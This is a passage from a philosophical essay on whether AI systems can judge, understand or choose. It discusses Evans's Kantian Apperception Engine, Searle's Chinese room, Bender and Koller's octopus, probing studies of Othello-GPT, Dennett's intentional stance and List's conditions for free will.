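| 5 | q | p | p |

The input covers only *a* and *b*, where *q* passes from *a* to *b*, disappears for a moment, and comes back at *a*. The engine needs a causal rule for every change, including the return of *q*. The invented sensor *c* makes a simple rule possible, because *q* has moved to *c* when it disappears from the readings. To satisfy the third condition, the engine also fills in a shade of grey for *c* at every moment.

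The four conditions alone did not determine this theory. Evans describes another theory that also satisfies them. It places every shade of grey under *p*, so that nothing ever changes and the theory needs no causal rules. The engine does not select it because Evans programmed the engine to prefer finer distinctions as well as shorter theories, and he acknowledges that Kant gives no guidance on how to choose.

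*Making sense of sensory input* (2019), by Evans and four colleagues, reports that the engine did well in a variety of domains and significantly outperformed the neural networks they compared it with, although they had not designed it specially for those tasks. They also switched off each of the four conditions in turn, and performance became noticeably worse every time. Evans (2020), in *Evaluating the Apperception Engine*, takes this to show that the conditions are vital.

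The comparison provides little evidence about current language models, since the networks that lost date from 2019 or earlier. The experiment with the conditions is more informative, because it compares the engine with weaker versions of itself. It supports the claim that Kant's conditions help a program find patterns in sensory data, but it doesn't settle whether a program that finds them has judged anything.

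The engine has a better claim than the insurer's network to reflecting judgement, because nobody gave it *p* and *q*. Evans fixed in advance what form its rules could take and which basic relations it could use, but a Kantian can hardly object to that, since Kant thought human minds also supply the basic forms of experience. The better objection is that Evans also fixed what counts as a good theory. The handler who thought of "damage by focused light" can ask whether the insurer has any use for such a category and drop it if not, whereas the engine keeps whichever theory best satisfies the criteria Evans set.

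So it matters how much "reflecting" includes. Yuk Hui's book *Kant Machine*, as e-flux (2026) summarises it, traces a history in which feedback becomes learning, and then reflection. Evans's engine shows that a machine can learn a new concept, but not that it can ask whether the concept was worth having.

### The "I think"

Kant also required a judge to be able to recognise her judgements as her own, since he held that "I think" must be able to accompany all my representations. If a handler writes on Monday that the damage was accidental and on Thursday that it was foreseeable, she has contradicted herself, because both verdicts are hers. Two handlers who wrote those verdicts separately would only have disagreed with each other.

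The Kant scholar Henry Allison, quoted in Tobias Schlicht's chapter of Kim and Schönecker's volume, objected that treating cognition as elaborate information processing leaves out "its self-conscious, apperceptive character". Hanna (2025) includes self-consciousness in the definition of intelligence, along with judging and caring. On this view, when the insurer's network outputs "accidental" or Evans's engine outputs "*a* is *p*", nobody has made a judgement.

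Putting "I think that" in front of every line of the engine's theory would change nothing about how the engine works. Evans has a better reply, arguing that the conditions for combining readings into one world are also the conditions for there being a self who perceives it. If he is right, an engine that meets these conditions does not need a self as an extra part. He could add that the engine already avoids contradictions of the handler's sort within a single theory, because its either-or judgements prevent it from treating a sensor as both *p* and *q* at the same time.

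The reply depends on how one reads Kant. He may have meant that experience is the unified combination of perceptions, or only that experience requires this unity and something more. Evans adopts the first, stronger reading. If the second is correct, the engine could meet all the conditions and still have no experience. Evans also distinguishes between connecting perceptions and being able to attach "I think" to each of them. He says that the ability presupposes the connections, but it does not follow that whatever connects its perceptions has the ability. The engine as built also fails to meet one of the conditions, because Evans left out Kant's requirement that simultaneous things causally affect each other.

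Evans's own account of rules raises another difficulty. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that rules don't settle strange cases. We know how to tell the time in different places on Earth, but not what "five o'clock on the sun" would mean. Evans answers that a Kantian mind keeps revising its rules, and that a mind which stopped doing so would be "merely a machine". But the engine receives its whole sequence of readings at once. It tries many theories, but it never has to withdraw one because of something it learned later. If the handler finds out next week that the owner once burnt a table in the same way, she will have to reopen the file and correct her own mistake.

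## Two views on whether symbol processing yields understanding

In the theory that Evans's engine wrote, the symbols *p* and *q* stand for the two states of a light sensor. Evans could read them that way because he knew the readings came from lights, whereas the engine had only the readings. The philosopher John Searle thought that every computer program is in this position. On his view, a better program handles its symbols better but comes no closer to understanding them. Several philosophers now answer Searle, and others who share his doubts, by citing findings about what happens inside language models.

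### The Chinese room

Searle published his argument in 1980. He imagined himself in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside push Chinese writing under the door. Searle, who knows no Chinese, looks up the shapes and pushes back the ones the rulebook specifies. The rulebook is so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. If they ask whether sunlight can burn a desk, Searle returns a sensible answer without knowing that the question was about desks.

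One can set out the argument, much as Searle did later, in four lines.

1. A program consists of formal rules, which pick out symbols by their shape and not by their meaning.
2. Minds have contents, since thoughts are about things.
3. Following formal rules is not enough, by itself, to give symbols a content.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, to have a mind.

The room example is meant to support premise 3. The man does everything a computer does when it runs the program, but he does not understand Chinese, so it seems that understanding cannot consist in running the program.

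Searle held that the brain is a machine whose biology produces understanding, so he accepted that machines can think. He rejected "strong AI", the claim that a computer would have a mind simply because it ran the right program. He compared a simulated mind to a simulated rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet. This comparison cannot settle the dispute, because a simulated sum is a real sum, and the two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition.

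According to the systems reply to Searle, the man is only one part of the room, as the processor is one part of a computer, and the whole room might understand Chinese although he does not. No single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese either. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, out in a field. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

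A defender of the reply can say that the man's head would then contain two barely connected sets of abilities. When asked in English whether he is hungry, he answers according to how he feels, but when asked in Chinese, he follows the rules, which may give a different answer. His honest report that he understands no Chinese comes from the English-speaking side, so it is poor evidence about the other. Searle thought the idea of a second understander was absurd, and that only someone already committed to strong AI would accept it. I don't think either side wins this exchange. The man's ignorance does not show that the whole system lacks understanding, but the defender has given no reason beyond the system's good answers to think that it has any.

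The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot, with a camera to see desks and an arm to touch them. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach the man as more symbols. The man might raise the robot's arm by following a rule and never know that there was an arm. Searle also pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that handling symbols is not enough, because the reply adds a causal connection with the world. He is right, but many of his opponents can accept this. Someone who wants to know whether a robot could understand may not mind if the program is only part of the explanation.

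### Grounding and the octopus

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, drew a more constructive lesson from the Chinese room. In 1990 he asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself rather than being "just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He called this the symbol grounding problem, and compared it to trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines every Chinese word in Chinese. The learner can follow one definition to the next without ever finding out what any of the words mean. Harnad proposed tying some basic symbols to an ability to recognise things through the senses, and building the rest from those.

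In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this worry to language models. In their thought experiment, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, two people on separate islands send each other messages by cable while a highly intelligent octopus listens in. The octopus has never seen a tree, but after enough eavesdropping it knows what people tend to say after "tree", and it can imitate one islander well enough to fool the other. Then one of the islanders invents a catapult and writes about it. The messages have never mentioned such a thing, so the octopus has no pattern to follow. Bender and Koller conclude that it never understood the earlier messages either, because it had learned only the form of the language and nothing had connected the words to the islands.

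Bender and Koller's argument is narrower than Searle's, which applies to any program, whatever its training. Theirs applies to systems trained on text alone, so it would not apply to a model that had also learned from pictures of catapults. But their argument can be tested, because they expect the octopus to fail when the subject is new.

If the test is only whether a system can respond sensibly to an unfamiliar device, language models often pass. One can invent a contraption, describe it to a chatbot, and get a reasonable answer about what would happen if the rope were shorter. Bender and Koller's defenders can reply that a language model resembles an octopus that has tapped every cable in the world, and so has read about many catapults. This is a fair point about the model's advantages, but it also means that text carries much more information about physical things than one would expect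 from overhearing small talk between two islands. Much of the thought experiment's persuasiveness depends on the messages being small talk.

### Five conditions on representation

Researchers can examine what happens inside a language model, which they can't do with the octopus. Goldstein and Levinstein use this access to ask whether models have internal states that can be true or false of the world. They collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation and argue that the internal activity of language models meets them all.

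Informational theories require an internal state to carry information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for such information in Llama-2, a family of language models that had learned only from text. They trained probes on the models' internal activity as the models processed the names of places and events. The probes could estimate where each place was and when each event happened, and the plotted estimates for places resembled a map of the world. This is strong evidence that the models meet the condition, but the condition is easy to meet, since smoke meets it too.

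A second condition, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is that the state must help cause what the system does. After "I ate these", a language model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". Researchers can alter the part of the model's activity that seems to encode the plural and see whether "apple" becomes more likely. Goldstein and Levinstein report that experiments of this kind have found representations of grammatical number that help cause language models' output.

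Fodor also thought that representations must combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Here Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment about mops by Sam Musker and Ellie Pavlick. When people decide whether something is a mop, they consider what it was made for, but they give more weight to its physical structure and how someone uses it. Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 stories about objects such as a bundle of cloth on a four-foot stick, and varied these details. Its answers shifted much as people's do. But the experiment looked only at GPT-4's answers, and Musker and Pavlick were reluctant to conclude that the model had a causal model of mops.

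Structural theories compare a representation to a map, in which the distances between symbols match the distances between towns. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick looked for this kind of match in GPT-3. They gave it grids of 0s containing a single 1 and asked which direction the 1 was in. After examples that used only north and east, it could answer correctly about south and west, which suggests that it represented the four directions in the right relation to one another. But structure alone cannot determine what a representation is about, as Goldstein and Levinstein accept, because different things may share the same structure.

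The fifth condition concerns history. A toad has a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving things, and it has that state because ancestors with it caught more flies. Teleosemantic theories hold that this history of selection gives the state its function, so the state can be wrong, as when the toad snaps at a pellet. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is also a kind of selection, since it keeps the weights that reduce error. They doubt it matters that mutations are random and changes to weights are not. A harder question is what training selects for, since the toad's state was selected because it helped catch flies, while a model's states were selected because they helped predict text about flies.

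Systems can also meet the conditions to different degrees. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to some extent, but say that language models meet them much more fully.

### Othello-GPT

Their main example is a small model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained on the board game Othello, with no sentences in its training data. Players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

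The model had a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the other four are full at the start). Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in the move lists of 20 million games, which a computer had generated by choosing legal moves at random. They did not give it the rules, show it a board or indicate which squares were neighbours. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

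To check whether the model had memorised the games, Li and colleagues trained one without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. On games from the missing quarter, the model's error rate was 0.02%. This rules out the idea that it was relying on memorised games, but doesn't show whether it could cope with anything very new, because the missing games follow the same rules on the same board.

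The researchers next trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity, which at each layer is a list of 512 numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂x₅₁₂

It computes one such score for each of the three answers and picks the highest. These probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with an extra layer, which can pick up more complicated patterns, were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer.

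A probe that powerful might have computed the board position from moves that the model had merely stored. Li and colleagues had partial evidence against this: the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained copy of the model, so its accuracy depended partly on something the model had learned in training. They got better evidence by changing the model's activity until the probe's output showed that one disc, say on E6, had turned from white to black, and then letting the model continue. If the model used this representation, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

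Li and colleagues scored the model's predictions in 2,000 cases. If four moves were legal on the altered board and the model's top four predictions included three of them, that counted as two errors, one for the illegal move included and one for the legal move missed. When they left the model's activity unchanged, its predictions averaged about 2.6 or 2.7 errors per case, judged against the altered board. When they changed the activity, the average fell to 0.12 for positions that could arise in play and 0.06 for positions that no legal game could reach. The second figure is more impressive because those positions could not have appeared in the model's training.

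This was an early result on a tiny model, and later work has both strengthened and complicated it. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) studied the same model. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that linear probes succeeded once researchers looked for "mine" and "yours" (the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent) instead of "black" and "white". The model had a simple representation of the board, but not the one people had expected. The first probes probably failed because the player changes every turn, so a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, and no fixed set of weights could pick out black.

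In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They found that all seven learned the layout of the Othello board, with up to 99% accuracy, and represented it in similar ways.

However, Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal board and more on shortcuts near the end of a game, perhaps because few squares are left and a shortcut takes less computation. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite work from 2024 suggesting that the model gets from the board to its moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. Other researchers tested models on games, logic puzzles and routes through a city, and found that a model could predict well despite having an incoherent picture of the underlying world. Beckmann and Queloz call Othello-GPT a "fruit fly" experiment because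 Othello has only 64 squares, three possible states for each, and no hidden information, so a model that can track an Othello board may still fail to track a more complicated situation, such as a dispute about a desk.

Searle could accept all of these results. He never said what was in the rulebook, and it might well tell the man to keep a grid of marks and update it after every message. The man would still not know that the marks stood for discs. So Othello-GPT is evidence against the view that these models work only from surface patterns of words. It is less useful against Searle, though it gives defenders of the systems reply evidence besides good answers.

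### Testing the replies

One of Goldstein and Levinstein's several replies to the grounding objection is that causes can be indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and the writing causes a model's internal states. A barometer's reading represents a coming storm although neither causes the other, since a fall in air pressure causes both, so a representation does not need direct contact with its object. But a photocopier that has copied a page about cats is also indirectly connected to cats, so such a connection is not enough for representation. Goldstein and Levinstein would agree, because they also require four other conditions.

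They also suggest that a capable octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists formed hypotheses about things too small to see. In support, they cite an experiment in which researchers trained models on sequences from a process with hidden states. The models' internal activity came to encode how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. This is the most interesting of the replies, but it doesn't establish what a model's states are about. Suppose people in a cinema play a game in which each of 64 seats holds a red hat, a blue hat or nothing, and the hats change by the rules of Othello. The list of moves would be the same as in Othello, so nothing in training on that list could make a model's states about discs rather than hats.

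This hardly matters for Othello, because the game is the same if it is played with hats instead of discs. It matters more for the insurer, who needs the model to have a state that is about burnt wood, not about something else with the same pattern of relations. A defender of the model can reply that ordinary language contains so many relations that very little else would fit them all. That may be right, but the experiments have not shown it.

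Their last reply is that the objection is fragile because many models now take in images as well as text. This works against the octopus argument but not against Searle, who had already responded in 1980 to the idea of adding cameras.

The "stochastic parrot" objection is that language models only combine words that tend to appear together. The phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that the paper broadly criticized the scale of the models, the sources of their data and the harms of human-like text, and that the claim about meaning was only one part of it. People later used the phrase as a complete theory of what the models are. The discovery of a board inside a model has no bearing on the paper's other criticisms.

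As a theory about meaning, the objection rests on an inference from how developers train a model to what the model can do. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that people also learn much from statistical patterns. This is true but a weak reply, since people also learn in other ways. A better reply is that representing the world may be a good way to predict text. The next word in a physics textbook depends on physics, just as the next legal move in Othello depends on the board. Othello-GPT shows that a model can learn to represent what its text describes, but not how often models trained on ordinary writing do so. Goldstein and Levinstein also list abilities that nobody trained models to have, such as picking up a new task from a few examples. A critic could call each of these more elaborate parroting, so the evidence from inside the models is stronger.

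### Levels of understanding inside a model

Beckmann and Queloz think that how much a single model relies on representations rather than shortcuts varies from task to task. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect, and distinguish three levels at which a model might do this.

A model connects different appearances of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared in response to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was its name, a description in another language or a photograph. The pattern was at its strongest only for that bridge. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern therefore affects what the model writes. In giving that answer, the model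 also applied a concept wrongly, and some philosophers think that something counts as a concept only if it can be applied wrongly.

At the level of facts, a model connects concepts to record how the world is, for instance that the bridge is in San Francisco. Some facts change, and Beckmann and Queloz cite Othello-GPT as a model that tracks the changes.

At the level of principles, a model replaces many separate facts with one method that produces them. The evidence comes from a small network that researchers trained to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. The network first memorised its examples, and much later found a method that worked for all of them. It treats each number as a turn around a clock with 113 hours. Turning 55 hours and then 71 more goes once around the clock and ends at 13.

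The network gives every possible answer *c* a score, which is highest when turning back by *c* steps returns to the start. For numbers *a* and *b*, the score on one circle is:

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Here *k* is the number of times that the circle goes round in 113 steps. With *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score almost as much. A faster circle separates the neighbours but gives high scores to some answers further away. The network adds up the scores from five circles. Two are enough to show why this works:

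| Answer to 55 + 71 | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.097 | 0.901 |
| 28 | 0.672 | 0.994 | 1.666 |

Only the correct answer does well on every circle. Beckmann and Queloz argue that this meets philosophers' main conditions for understanding why something is so, because one true principle now unifies a large number of facts. One objection is that a pocket calculator also adds by a general method, and nobody credits it with understanding. The network found its method, whereas engineers built in the calculator's, but it is not clear that understanding depends on how a method was acquired. It may be safer to say that the network has something that understanding requires.

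Beckmann and Queloz are careful about comparing models with people, stressing that a model's more general methods run alongside cruder ones without replacing them. For example, the insurer's system might work out from heat and suddenness that the burnt desk was an accident, then decide the next claim by the length of the letter.

### Arguing directly from what the systems do

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think this attention to mechanisms is a mistake. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that language models have beliefs and desires because they answer questions and make suggestions. They reason, roughly, that ChatGPT answers questions, that answering a question normally requires knowing something, and that knowing something means believing it. They also reason that making a suggestion involves having an aim. Goldstein and Levinstein contrast this approach with their own, which starts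 from theories of mind and checks the models against each.

The argument fits common sense. The desk's owner is right to think that the claims handler believes the desk is burnt, even though she has never seen inside the handler's head. But much depends on what "answers" means. In an undemanding sense, a railway timetable answers the question of when the next train leaves, though it has no beliefs. If answering requires belief, we would need to know whether ChatGPT has beliefs before we could say that it answers. Cappelen and Dever need a sense of the word that plainly applies to ChatGPT and also implies belief, and it isn't obvious that there is one.

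ELIZA seems to be a problem for them too, since it gave users the impression that it answered them. Defenders of the view reply that this impression soon disappears with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a language model, as Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) report in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. Freire and colleagues object that models can become less accurate as a conversation goes on, and that an impression that never faded could still be wrong, since a better program might just produce a stronger illusion. The second objection seems right to me. How long an impression lasts is some evidence about its cause, but Weizenbaum was already measuring duration in 1962 to score how well a program fooled people.

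### What representing leaves out

Goldstein and Levinstein claim less than Cappelen and Dever. They think the case for representation is strong but leave open whether AI systems have beliefs and desires, because these also depend on how a system is disposed to act.

Believing a claim takes more than representing it. To summarise the letter from the desk's owner, a model has to represent her claim that the groove appeared in one afternoon, but it can do this whether or not the claim is true, just as a handler who suspects fraud can. To believe the claim, the model would have to treat it as true when working out what to say or do next. Some researchers have reported that language models internally distinguish true statements from false ones. Levinstein and a colleague argued in 2024 that these studies were flawed, and Levinstein and Goldstein regard the question as unsettled. A model's answers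 may also change when a question is slightly reworded, which makes it harder to tell what the model believes.

Othello-GPT is even further from wanting anything. It represents the board well but does not try to win. It learned from random games and will predict a disastrous move for either side as readily as a brilliant one. Li and colleagues trained another version on championship games. When they traced which squares affected its predictions, they found that it relied on much more of the board than it needed to determine whether a move was legal, as a strong player would. But they had trained this version to continue the records of people who wanted to win, not to win games itself, and nothing they found inside it corresponds to caring who wins.

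AI agents are a more promising case, since they divide a task into parts, test their work, and try something else when a plan fails. People naturally describe such an agent as wanting to finish the task, and whether that is true depends partly on whether desires are states inside a system or patterns in what it does. If changing "sudden" to "gradual" inside the insurer's system made it refuse the claim, an engineer would know what the payment had depended on, but not yet whether the system paid because it wanted to treat the owner fairly, or whether it wanted anything at all.

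## The view that a system decides if that best explains its behaviour

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett contrasted two views of belief. Realists think that having a belief is like having a virus. Whether a woman has a virus depends on what is inside her, and a doctor who looks at her symptoms is making an educated guess about it. Interpretationists think that having a belief is more like having style, which nobody could find by looking inside her.

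An interpretationist could conclude that the insurer's AI agent wants to treat owners fairly if that makes the best sense of what it does, without first finding a desire among its weights. Dennett's view was close to interpretationism, and the philosopher Christian List has built on it to argue that AI systems can make real choices.

### Three ways to predict a chess program

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined a chess player trying to predict her computer opponent's next move. She could take any of three stances towards the computer.

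Someone taking the physical stance would predict what a computer's circuits will do from their present state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many parts for anyone to do it. People mostly take the physical stance when something has gone wrong, as when they predict that a computer will do nothing because it is unplugged.

From the design stance, she would ignore the circuits and base her prediction on the instructions in the program. She would have to assume that every part works as designed, so a fault could make her prediction wrong.

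From the intentional stance, she would assume that the computer knows where the pieces are and wants to win, and then work out the most rational move given that information and goal. This is riskier, because it also assumes that the program plays well. Yet Dennett thought it was her best hope, since the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. People take the same stance towards animals, for example when they predict that a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another will run towards the cheese.

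At this point Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He did not claim that the system really had them. Someone who preferred to speak of "belief-analogues" would predict the same moves. The choice of stance was practical, and the same person might take the intentional stance when playing against the computer and the physical stance when repairing it. On this account, the computer's desire to win could be a convenient fiction.

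### Why Dennett thinks the pattern is real

Twenty years later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that such patterns are not fictions. He began with a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. In each row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars. Sending the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, but sending the rule for the bars takes fewer. If random noise changes twenty of the dots, giving the position of each takes ten bits, so a list of exceptions adds 200 bits and the whole message is still much shorter than 900. As the noise increases, the list grows until the message is no shorter than one that gives the colour of every dot.

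Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of the data, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. A pattern can therefore be real even if it has exceptions.

He then applied this idea to the Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is either on or off. At every tick, a square with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a square with exactly two stays as it was, and every other square will be off. This rule determines everything that happens in the grid, and every square is visible. A large enough arrangement of squares could run any computer program, including one that plays chess against itself. An observer could predict the program's next move by applying the rule to a few trillion squares over a few hundred thousand ticks. If she realised that the squares were playing chess, she could instead work out the best move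 in her head and expect the program to make it. She would sometimes be wrong, but she would save an enormous amount of work.

People save as much work when they predict each other. In *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines a Martian who predicts human movements from physics alone. An Earthling hears one side of a telephone call and predicts that a car will arrive with someone carrying a bottle. To predict the same thing, the Martian has to calculate every movement on the way, including the driver getting out at a shop and back in, so the Earthling's success would look like magic to the Martian.

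Dennett called his position "mild realism". Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern also exists as structures in the brain. Dennett answered that the design of a bird's wing follows the principles of aerodynamics although nothing in the bird represents them. Richard Rorty thought that the pattern exists only for the observer. Dennett could reply that people who use a pattern to bet on the next dot in a series make money if the pattern is there and lose it if it is not.

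This view faces a problem when two different patterns predict the same behaviour equally well. Suppose one engineer predicts what the insurer's agent will do by assuming that it wants to pay good claims, another assumes that it wants to avoid complaints, and each is right on 95 claims in a hundred. Dennett accepted that there may be no ground for calling one such pattern right and the other wrong, but the difference could matter to a claimant who dislikes complaining. In *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, Pascal Engel (1995) objects that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for the role Dennett gives it, and that Dennett avoids saying how the intentional level relates to the physical ones. This is a serious problem for claims about exactly what an AI agent wants, but less so for the claim that its behaviour has some goal-directed pattern.

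### List's three conditions

Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, turns Dennett's approach into a test for choice. He does not mean by "free will" a power to break the laws of nature. He means the ordinary capacity that a judge has in mind when she treats a planned crime differently from harm that a sleepwalker causes. A system has it if it meets three conditions:

1. Intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
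2. Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
3. Causal control: those beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

Under the third condition, a handler's intention to pay for the desk makes the difference if she would not have paid without it and would still have paid with it in other, similar circumstances. The exact state of her brain does not make the difference, because she would also have paid if one neuron had fired a moment later. Engineers could test an AI agent in the same way. Changing its internal representation from "sudden" to "gradual" should stop the payment, and changes that leave this representation alone should not.

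Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well enough is by definition an intentional system. List allows a more cautious reading, in which if treating a system as an agent explains its behaviour well, that is evidence that it is one.

### How a deterministic program can have alternatives

A deterministic program seems to fail the second condition, because its exact state at one moment fixes what it does next. Some philosophers avoid this problem by saying that free will does not require alternatives. List keeps the requirement but argues that what is possible for a system depends on the level at which we describe it.

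Suppose the insurer's agent is deterministic. Its exact state includes every number in the network, and many exact states fit the same description of it as an agent:

| Exact state | Description as an agent | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ | Has read the letter, unsure whether the owner foresaw the damage | Pays |
| m₂ | The same | Refuses |
| m₃ | The same | Asks for a photograph |

Let f(m) be the action that follows from exact state m, and let M be the set of exact states that fit the description. The possible actions are then:

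given the exact state m: { f(m) }

given the description M: { f(m) : m ∈ M }

The first set always has one member. The second has three here, so at the level of beliefs and goals, the agent can pay, refuse or ask.

A critic may say that the second set only reflects our ignorance of the exact state. List answers that explanations of choice belong to the second level and assume that options exist at that level. An economist who explains why people buy one basket of goods assumes that they could have bought another, and listing the positions of their atoms would not improve her explanation.

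Still, alternatives of this kind are common. The order of a shuffled pack of cards is fixed, but the description "shuffled pack" allows any card to be on top, and nobody thinks the pack chooses. So the other two conditions must account for most of the difference between systems that decide and systems that don't.

Clear cases also raise a difficulty. If the agent's beliefs and goals all favour paying, every exact state that fits them may lead to payment, which would leave only one action in the second set. List discusses the similar case of Martin Luther, who supposedly said that he could do no other than stand by his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values. This is plausible, but it requires the agent-level description to allow an action that all of the agent's reasons oppose. Predictability alone is not a problem, since List's friends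 can predict that he will order a drink without alcohol and the choice is still his.

### A thermostat, a chess program and an AI agent

One can say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold and wants it to be warmer. List denies that the thermostat has free will, because a mechanical explanation of its behaviour is just as good and arguably simpler.

List says the same about a chess program, which one can describe as a rule that takes each position to the next. This is less convincing, because the only manageable way to state the rule for a good program may be "make the move that scores highest". He concedes in a footnote that this may still leave choice in the explanation. Dennett also thought that opponents of the best programs had no other workable way to predict them.

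The AI agent has a better claim to making decisions than either. If it writes to the owner for a photograph of the windowsill, the natural explanation is that it wants to know where the bowl stood, and nobody can yet explain the request as usefully by describing the model's weights. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher, examined two agents built on language models and found that generative AI meets all three conditions. The philosopher Sven Nyholm has objected that such systems do nothing until a person prompts them, so people and machines act together. List replies that a system may have phases of agency, as a hibernating animal does. A more pressing doubt, which only experiments can settle, is whether the agent would pursue the same goal if someone reworded the letter.

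List's wording affects which systems pass. In his first draft, from late 2024, List required that viewing the system as a choosing agent be "explanatorily indispensable". By March 2025 he asked only for "good explanatory reasons", a phrase he kept in the abstract of the final version that August. The change avoids a problem with the first wording, under which the agent would lose its free will if engineers learned to explain everything it does from its weights, even though nothing about it had changed. The handler would lose free will too if neuroscientists did the same with the handler's brain, as they might one day. Under the second wording both would keep it, provided that the explanation in terms of goals was still the better one.

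But the weaker wording also covers systems that people could explain in another way with some effort, which may include a strong chess program. List tries to exclude the chess program by requiring that the explanation in terms of choice be "explanatorily superior". That explanation is superior for the program's opponent, though perhaps not for its programmer, and List does not say whose purposes count.

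An account with this result may seem to attribute choice too readily. List also thinks that corporations arguably meet his conditions for free will, so the insurer itself may have it. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests the best reply on Dennett's behalf, which is that an explanation in terms of wants must bring out similarities that a chemical explanation would miss. A thermostat does badly by this standard, because "It turns the heating on below 19 degrees" already covers thermostats of every construction, and mentioning a desire adds nothing. The agent does better, because asking for a photograph, searching old files and rereading the policy have little in common except that each is a way of finding out what happened.

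### Characters and the systems that play them

A language model that handles claims may write that it decided to pay because refusing would be unfair. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed treating such remarks as role-play, and Henry Shevlin examines their proposal in detail in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026). On this view, the model plays a character, in this case a fair-minded claims handler, and the character appears to make the decision. We can use the character's beliefs and goals to predict what the model will write, as we do with a character in a novel, without supposing that the model itself has beliefs or goals.

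This view handles some odd cases well. Anthropic once had an instance of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending machine in its offices. Claudius said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A real intention to put on a tie can't explain this behaviour, but a human shopkeeper might say such a thing, and the model had learned from human writing.

Shanahan and colleagues recognise a gap in the comparison with acting. An actor who plays an angry man really intends to sound angry, and that intention explains the performance. If nothing behind the model's character has intentions, something else must explain why the character is so coherent. Shevlin considers a comparison with a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of it, and a readable story emerges without an author. He thinks the comparison fits early language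 models, which drifted between voices, but not current assistants, which keep a consistent personality, take in new information and work with other systems.

Payments create a further difficulty for the role-play view. When an actor playing a claims handler approves a claim, nobody receives any money, but when the agent approves one, £1,200 reaches the owner's account. Anyone who calls the agent's decision fictional must say what it lacks, given that its effects are real. Dennett could add that a character consistent enough for us to predict hundreds of payments is already a real pattern. The role-play view is more helpful when the character changes. If a small change in the instructions turns a generous handler into a strict one, there may be an answer to what each character wanted but none to what the model wanted.

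Shevlin sorts views about language models by their answers to two questions:

| Framework | Do the models have mental states? | Is it appropriate to ascribe them? |
|---|---|---|
| Mindless machines | No | No |
| Mere roleplayers | No | Yes, as a useful heuristic |
| Minimal cognitive agents | Yes, a few, such as beliefs and desires | Yes, literally |

Dennett's interpretationism and List's account both fit the third framework most easily. The second framework is a stronger version of what Shanahan and colleagues proposed, since they avoided firm claims about whether the models have minds. Supporters of the first framework often argue that a model "just" predicts the next word. Shevlin replies that a correct description at one level does not exclude another, just as neuroscience does not show that people lack beliefs.

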